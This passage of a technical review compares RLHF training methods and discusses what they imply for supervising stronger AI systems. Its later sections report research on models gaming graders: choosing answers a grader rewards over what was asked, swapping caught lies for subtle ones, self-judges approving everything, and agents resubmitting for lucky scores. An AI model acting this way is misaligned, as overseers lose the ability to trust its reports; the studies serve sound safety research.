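The last row differs little from expert iteration. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, no baseline, and new samples from the policy after every update, REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, exactly as expert iteration does.

### How far best-of-n moves the policy

To compare best-of-n with other methods at equal KL divergence, researchers use the formula

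$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

We can derive the formula by giving each response a rank $u$, the share of the starting model's samples that score no higher. For a single random sample, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the density of its rank is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the chosen responses, which equals $\log n$ plus $(n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That average is $-1/n$, so the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

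| $n$ | Upper bound on the KL divergence | Highest possible win rate against one sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |

The last column is $n/(n+1)$, the chance that the best of $n$ samples beats one extra sample when the same scorer judges them. The extra sample wins only if it is the best of all $n+1$, and each sample is equally likely to be the best.

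Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that the same response never comes up twice. If a model can give only a right and a wrong answer, each with probability one half, selection can at most make it always right. The divergence therefore never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula gives 3.17 for 64 samples and keeps growing with $n$.

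The bound is nearly exact when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, as it usually is for long, varied text. It can be far too high for short answers or low temperatures. Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries per post at a temperature of 0.1, so the policy may have moved much less than the 2.3 that the formula gives.

### Distilled best-of-n against reinforcement learning

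Best-of-n and RLHF look like different kinds of method, but they have closely related optima. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper from Google DeepMind, show that, apart from a correction for repeated samples,

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,u(y)^{n-1} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(n-1)\log u(y)}.$$

This policy maximises the KL-penalised objective when the reward is $\log u(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$, so raising $n$ has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The logarithm makes this reward much more sensitive to bad responses than to good ones. A response at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, a median response gets −0.69, and the best response gets 0.

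A policy can approach this target through SFT on the winning responses, which minimises the forward KL divergence, or through a policy gradient on its own samples with $\log u$ as the reward, which minimises the reverse KL divergence. Both methods use the same starting model, scorer and target, so comparing them shows the combined effect of fresh samples and the negative gradient, but not the separate effect of each. On XSum, a summarisation task, with $n = 8$, SFT produced summaries with a worse average log rank than the policy gradient or an equal mixture of the two objectives, which did about equally well.

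For larger models, Sessa and colleagues used a version of the mixture called J-BOND. Its target is the best of two samples from a slowly updated average of recent policies, so it changes as the policy improves. They trained Gemma 7B with J-BOND and with REINFORCE at four strengths of KL penalty. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, J-BOND reached a higher reward than any REINFORCE run.

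The J-BOND result is weak evidence for imitation, although Google used the method for several of its 2024 open models. Half of J-BOND's update is itself a policy gradient on fresh samples, which penalizes any response that scores below both samples from the target. The comparison also scores both methods with the reward model they trained on, so it does not show which policy people would prefer.

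Repeating best-of-n takes fewer samples than one large selection. The best of four samples from a best-of-4 policy is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original, and a third round makes it the best of 64. Three rounds therefore need 12 samples per prompt instead of 64, provided that the policy learns each round's target perfectly. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if nothing pulls the policy back toward its starting point, these rounds converge to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, according to the scorer. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty also ends with the highest-scoring responses. In principle, then, discarding failures does not make expert iteration worse, and any shortfall must come from limited samples and imperfect fitting.

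### An early ranking of the methods

Dubois, Li and colleagues tested much of the table on shared data in *AlpacaFarm* (2023). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations and had crowdworkers compare pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers then judged each trained model's responses to 805 new instructions against those of OpenAI's Davinci003. The win rates are uncertain by about 1.7 percentage points either way.

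| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 50.7% |
| SFT on the best samples | 45.7% |
| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations (the starting model) | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 40.7% |
| SFT on the preferred response in each comparison | 37.9% |

Training the model to imitate the preferred responses either did not improve it or made it worse. Temperature may explain part of the drop, because the responses were sampled from the starting model at a temperature of 1.0 and the evaluation used 0.7. Training on the more random text could undo some of the benefit of sampling at the lower temperature.

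The same comparisons became useful once a reward model was trained on them. Using that model to choose among 1,024 samples gained 6.4 points over the starting model, but SFT on the chosen samples kept only 1.4 of those points. PPO gained 10.8. Dubois and colleagues call the SFT method expert iteration, but they describe sampling once and then training, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Its low ranking is therefore weak evidence of what repeated rounds would achieve.

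Dubois and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may be an important ingredient, since methods that learned directly from the comparisons did badly. DPO was an exception, and it matched PPO's 46.8% win rate when language models supplied the comparisons and judged the results. The crowdworkers did not evaluate DPO. DPO has a negative gradient but uses neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples, so this evidence suggests that learning from rejected responses mattered more than either.

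Answer length also makes the ranking harder to interpret, because the crowdworkers preferred long answers. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, choosing the best of 16 raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it further. The ranking also depended on the judge. When Dubois and colleagues took all their comparisons from a single GPT-4 prompt, which was much more consistent than people are, best-of-1,024 scored well above PPO.

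### Discarding the failures

Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct test of the negative gradient on mathematics by comparing GRPO with expert iteration, which they call RAFT. Each round used 1,024 problems from a pool of about 860,000, with four solutions to each. RAFT++ is the version that corrects for older samples and ignores those whose probability has already changed too much. Xiong and colleagues tuned every method. The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

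| Method | Failures it trains on | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | None | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | None | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | All | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Those on problems with a mix of results | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Those on problems with a mix of results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on the Qwen model, while better handling of old samples improved RAFT by 3.8. Training on failures therefore added little to the final score in this experiment, but it did affect the course of training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed as its outputs lost variety, and GRPO overtook it. In the Llama model, loosening the limit on how far the probability of a successful response could rise preserved more variety and improved later training. These results agree with Zhu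 and colleagues' finding that training only on successes narrows a model's range of solutions.

REINFORCE did worse than RAFT++ with both models, even though it learned from failures as well as successes. Its reward was +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, with no baseline. When all four attempts at a problem fail, REINFORCE tries to make all four less likely, although they have the same score. GRPO gives such a group zero weight.

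Xiong and colleagues tested whether this explains GRPO's advantage by changing REINFORCE one step at a time on the Llama model. Dropping problems whose answers were all wrong raised the training reward most. Dropping those whose answers were all correct did little, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. They conclude that most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE comes from discarding the all-wrong problems.

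One of their variants, which subtracts the group's average reward, does not fit this conclusion. It also gives an all-wrong group a weight of zero, so it should have brought the same benefit, but it did not improve the reward. This variant also changes the weights in groups with both successes and failures. If one attempt in four succeeds, the success's weight goes from +1 to +1.5 and each failure's from −1 to −0.5. Perhaps that change cancelled the benefit, but the experiment does not show this.

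*RL in Name Only?* (2025) goes further and argues that, under the usual assumptions about language models, GRPO reduces to repeated SFT on filtered samples. Its version of SFT performed about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and Countdown. But that version also learned from wrong answers, so it had every ingredient in the last row of the table of methods. The result is therefore more useful for classifying GRPO than for identifying which ingredients it needs.

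### The same problems with and without reinforcement learning

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a far larger gap on a task from *Learning from Less* (2026), which studied reinforcement learning with little data. One problem is to take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median (the lower of the two middle values), which is 652. A program can generate and check any number of such problems.

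In September 2026, before any training, Chaudhry registered the main comparisons, a prediction for each, and a rule for what would count as a difference. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO both trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 73 problems, with the same checking program. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model wrote 192 solutions to each problem before training, then trained on the correct ones. GRPO made 300 updates and sampled eight solutions to each of eight problems before every update. Figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

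| Training | Accuracy on 300 new problems |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 66.9% |
| Three rounds of it, each sampling from the latest policy | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry tried nine settings for rejection-sampling fine-tuning on these problems but used a published recipe for GRPO without searching for better settings. GRPO sampled more solutions in total (19,200 versus 14,016), but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets of 100 problems where the numbers of samples were equal. Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results.

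The rewards also had to be informative. In single runs on one of the other sets, GRPO reached 78.7% when correct answers were rewarded, 63.7% when any clearly stated final answer was rewarded, and 47.7% when rewards were random.

GRPO's models wrote longer solutions and hit the length limit more often, and a solution that hits the limit counts as wrong. Doubling the limit at test time widened the lead to 15.0 points. On harder problems than those in training, GRPO's solutions hit the original limit so often that Chaudhry draws no conclusion from the scores.

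Single-round rejection sampling raised accuracy, averaged over eight random samples per problem, from 42.5% to 51.2%. But rewarding the model only for clearly stating an answer raised it to 60.3%, so the model may mostly have learned to finish its solutions and present an answer. GRPO reached 76.3%. In a smaller test, the untrained model solved 98% of the problems when given 64 attempts, and none of the methods improved on that, so GRPO's contribution was to make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

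### What is left in the remaining 7.7 points

Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points (95% interval 0.2 to 6.2). Chaudhry added this test too after seeing the first results. Scoring the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The three-round version also made more updates and trained on more solutions, so fresher samples may not account for all of the 3.2 points.

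The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of several differences. GRPO makes wrong solutions less likely, whereas even the three-round version only discards them. GRPO also resamples 300 times instead of three, so the 7.7 points include any effect of the other 297 rounds. Its learning rate was five times higher, and it drew more samples.

The two methods also weight problems differently. Suppose the model solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then trains on seven times as many solutions to the easy problem as to the hard one. GRPO gives each correct solution to the easy problem a score of +0.38 and the one correct solution to the hard problem +2.65. Seven times 0.38 is about 2.65, so correct solutions get the same total weight for both problems.

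The small share of solutions that came from hard problems may matter a good deal here. In the set that mixed easy, medium and hard problems equally, the hard third supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Hard problems were also where GRPO gained most. On the 100 hardest test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the models trained once on their own correct solutions scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the model trained with GRPO on the 73 problems scored 52.7%. Chaudhry suggests testing a cap on the number of solutions per problem, which would take little computing, but did not have the computing budget to run it.

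Chaudhry's result is compatible with that of Xiong and colleagues. Xiong's positive-only method resampled every round from a pool of 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry's made several passes over one fixed set of solutions to 73 problems. Together, the studies suggest that a model can do well without training on failures but learns little from a single batch of its own successes. Chen and colleagues' results on forgetting are consistent with this: SFT on a model's own correct answers worked well only when new samples replaced the old ones at each pass.

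### Does reinforcement learning win by choosing its problems?

In February 2026, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* proposed that reinforcement learning generalises better mainly because GRPO skips problems on which all its attempts get the same score. This accidental filter concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT also trains on examples that are too hard.

The study used models that handle images. The model answered each training question eight times, and the question counted as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. SFT on hard questions alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it by 14.1 on artistic renderings of the same objects. SFT on medium questions raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 on the renderings. The table gives the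 average over four tests that differed from the training data.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| GRPO on all examples | 58.3% | 59.5% |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0% | 60.4% |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4% | 62.1% |

Filtered SFT did better than GRPO on average. But its best version included the easy examples, which GRPO ignores, so focusing on medium-difficulty examples cannot be what helped most. The results fit a simpler explanation, that hard examples do harm. Hard examples made up 13.5% of one of the training sets, produced larger updates than other examples, and noticeably lowered accuracy even when they made up only 5% of the data.

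This account overlaps with the explanation that credits training on the model's own samples. When a model gets a question wrong in all eight attempts, it would rarely give the demonstrated answer. Training on that answer therefore changes the policy a lot, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute forgetting to such large changes. The difficulty filter may help because it removes the demonstrations least like the model's own text.

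Chaudhry tested the filter on rejection-sampling fine-tuning by training only on the 73 of 100 problems that the untrained model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. Chaudhry had predicted that this would recover most of GRPO's 8.2-point lead over rejection sampling on all 100. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.7 points, with an interval from −5.2 to 0.0. Because the drop is close to the variation between machines, Chaudhry concludes only that the filter did not help.

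Filtering in advance made no clear difference to GRPO either, since groups with equal scores already give it no training signal. On all 100 problems, the share of these groups rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end.

The test is evidence against the idea that choosing problems explains GRPO's lead over rejection sampling, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary SFT. In the image study, the hard examples had correct answers that the model had failed to give. Rejection sampling produces few examples of hard problems, and the model wrote all the answers itself. The filter therefore removed harmful examples in the image study but had almost nothing to remove in the rejection sampling test.

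### Why the contributions need not add up

Chaudhry's figures of 30% for resampling and 70% for everything else don't necessarily show how much credit each deserves, because the size of each part can depend on the order of the steps. The parts would add up to the whole in any order, because any series of steps from one method to another adds up to the total difference between them.

Suppose fresh samples alone add 3 points, a negative gradient alone adds 1, and the two together add 10. If a researcher adds fresh samples first, they account for 3 points and the negative gradient for 7, but in the reverse order the negative gradient accounts for 1 and fresh samples for 9. Ingredients can also substitute for each other. If each alone adds 8 points and both together add 10, removing either one lowers the gain by only 2, so an ablation makes both look unimportant.

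There is good reason to expect the first pattern, because making one mistake less likely moves probability to the next most plausible answer, which may be another mistake that only fresh samples will reveal. The second pattern is also plausible, because online training lost its advantage in Swamy and colleagues' experiments when the offline comparisons already came from the SFT model's own samples.

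In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, too, whether the negative gradient helped or hurt depended on which problems the failures came from. Relative to RAFT++, training on all failures (REINFORCE) lowered the Qwen model's score by 2.2 points and the Llama model's by 3.4. Training on failures only from problems with mixed results (Reinforce-Rej) raised their scores by 0.3 and 0.9 points.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a much larger interaction, this one between reinforcement learning and the demonstrations that come before it. Their problems use arithmetic on 11 symbols with scrambled names. In half of the problems, the model must find the result of a series of operations. In the other half, it is given the result and must find the starting value. Working forward suits the first kind and working backward suits the second, though either method can solve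 both.

Researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with 2 to 5 steps, using demonstrations of either one method or a random mixture of methods. They then ran GRPO on problems with 6 to 9 steps.

| Demonstrations | After SFT, 2–5 steps | After GRPO, 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backward only | About 80% | About 50% |
| A random mixture | About 80% | At least 95% |

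Varied demonstrations don't improve the score after SFT, but they improve it by 35 to 45 points after GRPO. The model that had seen both methods learned during GRPO to match the method to the problem, while the others had only one method to use. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge during GRPO. In this setting, it makes no sense to divide credit for the final score between reinforcement learning and the demonstrations, because most of the benefit of each requires the other.

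### A factorial design

Measuring how the ingredients interact requires a factorial design, an experiment that runs every combination of their settings. For the gap that Chaudhry measured, three ingredients with two settings each would give eight combinations.

| Ingredient | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Once, from the starting model | Before every update |
| Wrong solutions | Discard them | Push them down |
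| Weight of a problem | In proportion to its correct solutions | Equal for every problem with mixed results |

Choosing the first setting for every ingredient gives rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and choosing the second for every ingredient gives a method close to GRPO. All eight combinations should use the same problems, checking program, number of samples and number of updates. Each needs its own learning-rate search, since a rate that suits one may ruin another. The versions that lower the probability of old wrong solutions also need a limit on how far it can fall, because otherwise the updates would keep lowering it after the policy has stopped writing those solutions.

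The effect of fresh samples is the average difference across the four pairs of combinations that differ only in sampling. This effect depends on the negative gradient if it differs between the two pairs that discard wrong solutions and the two that lower their probability.

Running each combination three times would take 24 runs. Chaudhry's runs on the 73 problems had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If these runs vary as much, the standard error would be about 0.6 points for the effect of one ingredient and 1.1 for an interaction between two, so an interaction would have to exceed about 2 points to be detectable. A GRPO run on those problems took Chaudhry about 8 hours on one graphics processor, so 24 runs could take up to about 200 hours before any tuning, compared with 253 hours for Chaudhry's whole project.

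Varying a fourth ingredient, the source of the scores, would also test the simple-verifier hypothesis, but it would double the number of combinations. Half the runs would use the checking program, and the other half would use a reward model trained on a limited number of the program's verdicts. Testing the role of human skill at judging would require a separate experiment in which the same people both write and judge, because the checking program replaces human raters.

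## What the explanations imply for supervising stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, such as a very large code base or a long research project. A common argument for optimism about it starts from the success of RLHF:

1. Models trained on human judgements outperform models trained on human demonstrations.
2. So people judge work better than they produce it.
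3. This will still be true of work that no person could produce.
4. So human judgement can guide systems stronger than their supervisors.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because RLHF differs from SFT in other ways too. Reinforcement learning has beaten SFT where a program did all the judging, and a reward for length alone produced most of a typical win over SFT. The third step doesn't follow either, since RLHF can beat SFT while the model is still well below its judges' level, as it did on Wu and colleagues' book summaries. RLHF's record supports a more modest claim, that when people can read and understand the work, their choices contain enough information to train on.

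In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known case for building on human judgement. He gives the results of RLHF and the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation" as separate reasons for optimism. He defends the principle with examples from other fields, so his case does not depend on the inference above.

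### Is evaluation generally easier than generation?

Leike plans to have AI systems do most of the research on alignment (making AI do what people intend) while people focus on checking it. This saves effort only if checking the research takes less work than doing it.

He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly, that buyers can compare phones they could never build, and that employers assess staff in far less time than the jobs take. Most computer scientists also believe that many problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. This last example is weaker than it looks, because the class of problems in question, NP, is defined to include only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell whether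 an arbitrary program will.

Leike's closest parallel to alignment research is peer review. A paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions. Some of this agreement is expected by chance because committees reject most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions.

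He also names exceptions, the most important for oversight being work designed to deceive. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and an evaluator who did not know the trick would miss it. If code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks such failures are normal. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he says that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers overlook. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to be in the buyer's position, since they don't fully understand what they want or what to look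 for.

He gives other examples in reply to comments. A customer who receives a large piece of code from a contractor can in principle verify it formally, but stating exactly what it should do may take as much work as writing the code. If a product needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly and it fails, no one can tell from the failure whether any particular worker did a good job.

One commenter answers that a buyer with an hour to choose a fridge needs one worth its price, not the best possible one, and that people gain enormously from relying on work they have barely checked. Another notes that an author can stick to methods she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever she is sent. But a reviewer can send back anything she can't follow, so the dangerous cases are those she wrongly thinks she has understood.

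Leike and Wentworth could both be right, because Leike is talking about how much easier it is to check work than to do it, and Wentworth about whether the check catches the flaws that matter. Comparing two fridges is far easier than building one, but the comparison may still miss a seal that will fail in three years. Leike's claim is enough where people can notice and correct mistakes later, but Wentworth's question matters more where one missed flaw could be catastrophic. Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance of successfully delegating most alignment work, but he doesn't expect delegation to work as a rule.

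### If the gain comes from judging

If RLHF works mainly because people are good judges, developers should focus on helping them judge better. One way is to have a model critique the work being judged. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observes that deciding whether a reported bug is real is much easier than finding it, and labelers in a study by Saunders and colleagues found more flaws with a model's help. Another is debate, where two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. A third is decomposition, which splits a judgement into smaller ones.

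Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested a simple form of decomposition with a language model as the judge. They turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements and rewarded a response for the share it met. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, so if the errors are independent, the average of $K$ verdicts has a variance of at most $1/(4K)$. With nine items, the largest possible standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Training on these rewards raised scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.1 points. But averaging doesn't help with a mistake the judge makes on every item, and a response that fails only one requirement, even an essential one, still gets most of the reward.

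The benefit of choosing also shrinks as judges become less accurate. A judge who picks the better of two responses with probability $p$ achieves a fraction $2p-1$ of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. For InstructGPT's labelers, that fraction is about 68% if each was right 84% of the time.

Judging AI safety research is much harder. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, when two researchers compared the same two proposals for a question, they agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. If the researchers were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. That accuracy gives only 24% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would give.

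The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When strongly confident in a judgement, they agreed with researchers outside their pair 68% of the time. To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only where the two scores differed by at least 2 points out of 5. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. Because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, this figure measures only how often experts agree on the clearest cases after discussion.

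The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the best of 19 models would score about 60% on average even if they all guessed. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests some real skill. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the best models at the time on general tests of agentic work, scored near chance.

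Both sides might do better with more time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculates that the researchers spent only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and notes that the models could not search the web. But more time costs more, which matters if RLHF succeeds because comparisons are cheap. At the $150 an hour that another study paid its safety researchers, spending ten minutes on each of two proposals costs $50. Raghavendra and colleagues found that an ordinary human comparison costs $0.67, about 75 times less, although one scored proposal can be used in several comparisons.

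### If the gain comes from the training method

Fresh samples and negative gradients raise whatever score the developer supplies. If they produce most of RLHF's gain, training can still look successful after the judgements behind the score become unreliable.

Suppose that a developer keeps whichever of 16 responses a judge scores highest, and that the judge's scores and the responses' true quality follow a joint normal distribution. The table shows the average improvement over a random response, in standard deviations.

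| Correlation between score and quality | Rise in score | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.77 | +1.41 |
| 0.2 | 1.77 | +0.35 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 1.77 | −0.35 |

The developer sees the same rise in every row. The last row could describe a task where the most persuasive answers tend to be wrong, a possibility Wen and colleagues raised in their disputed study of misled raters.

A model may also learn to aim at the score itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a model from late in training for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

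The researchers measured this tendency by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the model's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while its developers prefer ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed its developers' preferences instead. Giving the grader and developers opposite preferences matters because a model trained only on documents about the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

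Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved during one reinforcement-learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader, while preferences between the other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it believed its grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, whereas the early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

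As a check, the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 result comes from a single training run, and the study did not compare reinforcement learning with an equal amount of SFT. SFT can produce the same tendency, since the researchers used it to build test models that deferred to a grader.

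Negative gradients can replace lies that graders catch with lies they miss. Suppose a model that cannot finish a task may admit failure, tell an obvious lie or tell a subtle one. If graders catch only the obvious lie, lowering its probability moves most of that probability to whichever of the other two the model already favours, which may be the subtle lie. Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what a model believes its graders reward.

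### If the gain comes from simple standards

If the simple-verifier hypothesis is right, reward models should help less on tasks where the standard for good work is complicated. Scoring a summary's faithfulness to a short post may be simple, but scoring the value of a research proposal probably isn't, because that value depends on what others have tried, what is feasible and what future systems will be like. A network trained on too few judgements that apply a complicated standard will still learn a rule, but the rule may fit those judgements for the wrong reasons.

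TASTE contains an example of this. When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, the models often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Reinforcement learning on such judgements would produce proposals that use popular techniques and answer the question neatly.

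Systems that train on their own verification depend even more on answers being easier to check than to produce. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on reasoning problems without giving them the correct answers. The model answered each problem several times. If most answers agreed, the method treated the majority answer as correct and used it to teach the model to verify. If the answers varied widely, the model checked the leading candidates itself, and the method skipped the problem when none passed.

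On those uncertain problems, the model's own checking picked the right answer up to about 5 points more often than a majority vote, but on the rest it had almost no advantage. With one attempt per problem, the full method scored an average of 9.8 points higher than an earlier label-free method. The model's checking therefore helps a little on problems where the model is uncertain, but the method needs answers it can count as votes, and it would accept a mistake that most attempts share.

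Without some such anchor, the verifier can become more lenient. Dash and colleagues also let one model write responses and judge them against the checklists. By step 400, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself had risen. Because the same parameters did both jobs, approving everything was an easier way to raise the reward than writing better responses. Preventing this took a penalty for approving too much and labelled examples, which require somebody who can already judge the work.

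### Research that a program can score

Some alignment research doesn't need difficult judgements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five Claude agents to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and saw the scores. Their best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score, without significant losses on three tests of general ability. These methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

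Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result does show how much a reliable, easily computed score helps a system that can try many ideas.

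In a further test, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit provided the score, so Sonnet 5 didn't have to outperform the model it supervised.

Good scores can still be misleading. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score. They also found that gains on a single benchmark did not carry over to others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier project in which agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under weak supervision. The agents' methods closed 97% of the remaining gap to a model trained on correct labels. But calculating that figure requires the correct labels, which nobody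 has for work that people cannot check.

Research without such a score is a larger worry. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI tries to deceive them. They explain in the forum version that research agents share weights, data and methods, so their errors are correlated. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if the errors are independent, but 10% if the only possible source of error is an assumption they all share.

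Leike, now at Anthropic, accepts part of this concern. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports little progress on hard tasks without clear measures of success, despite months of work on overseeing them. He remains optimistic because much alignment research is measurable, and because people should be able to understand what a human-level automated researcher does in their own field. The low initial agreement in TASTE counts against the second reason, but those researchers were judging plans. Finished experiments should be easier to judge because others can repeat them and inspect the results.

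Even so, completed work can be hard to follow. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the research group Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes with jargon-heavy explanations. Researchers who read these records often misunderstood what the agents had done.
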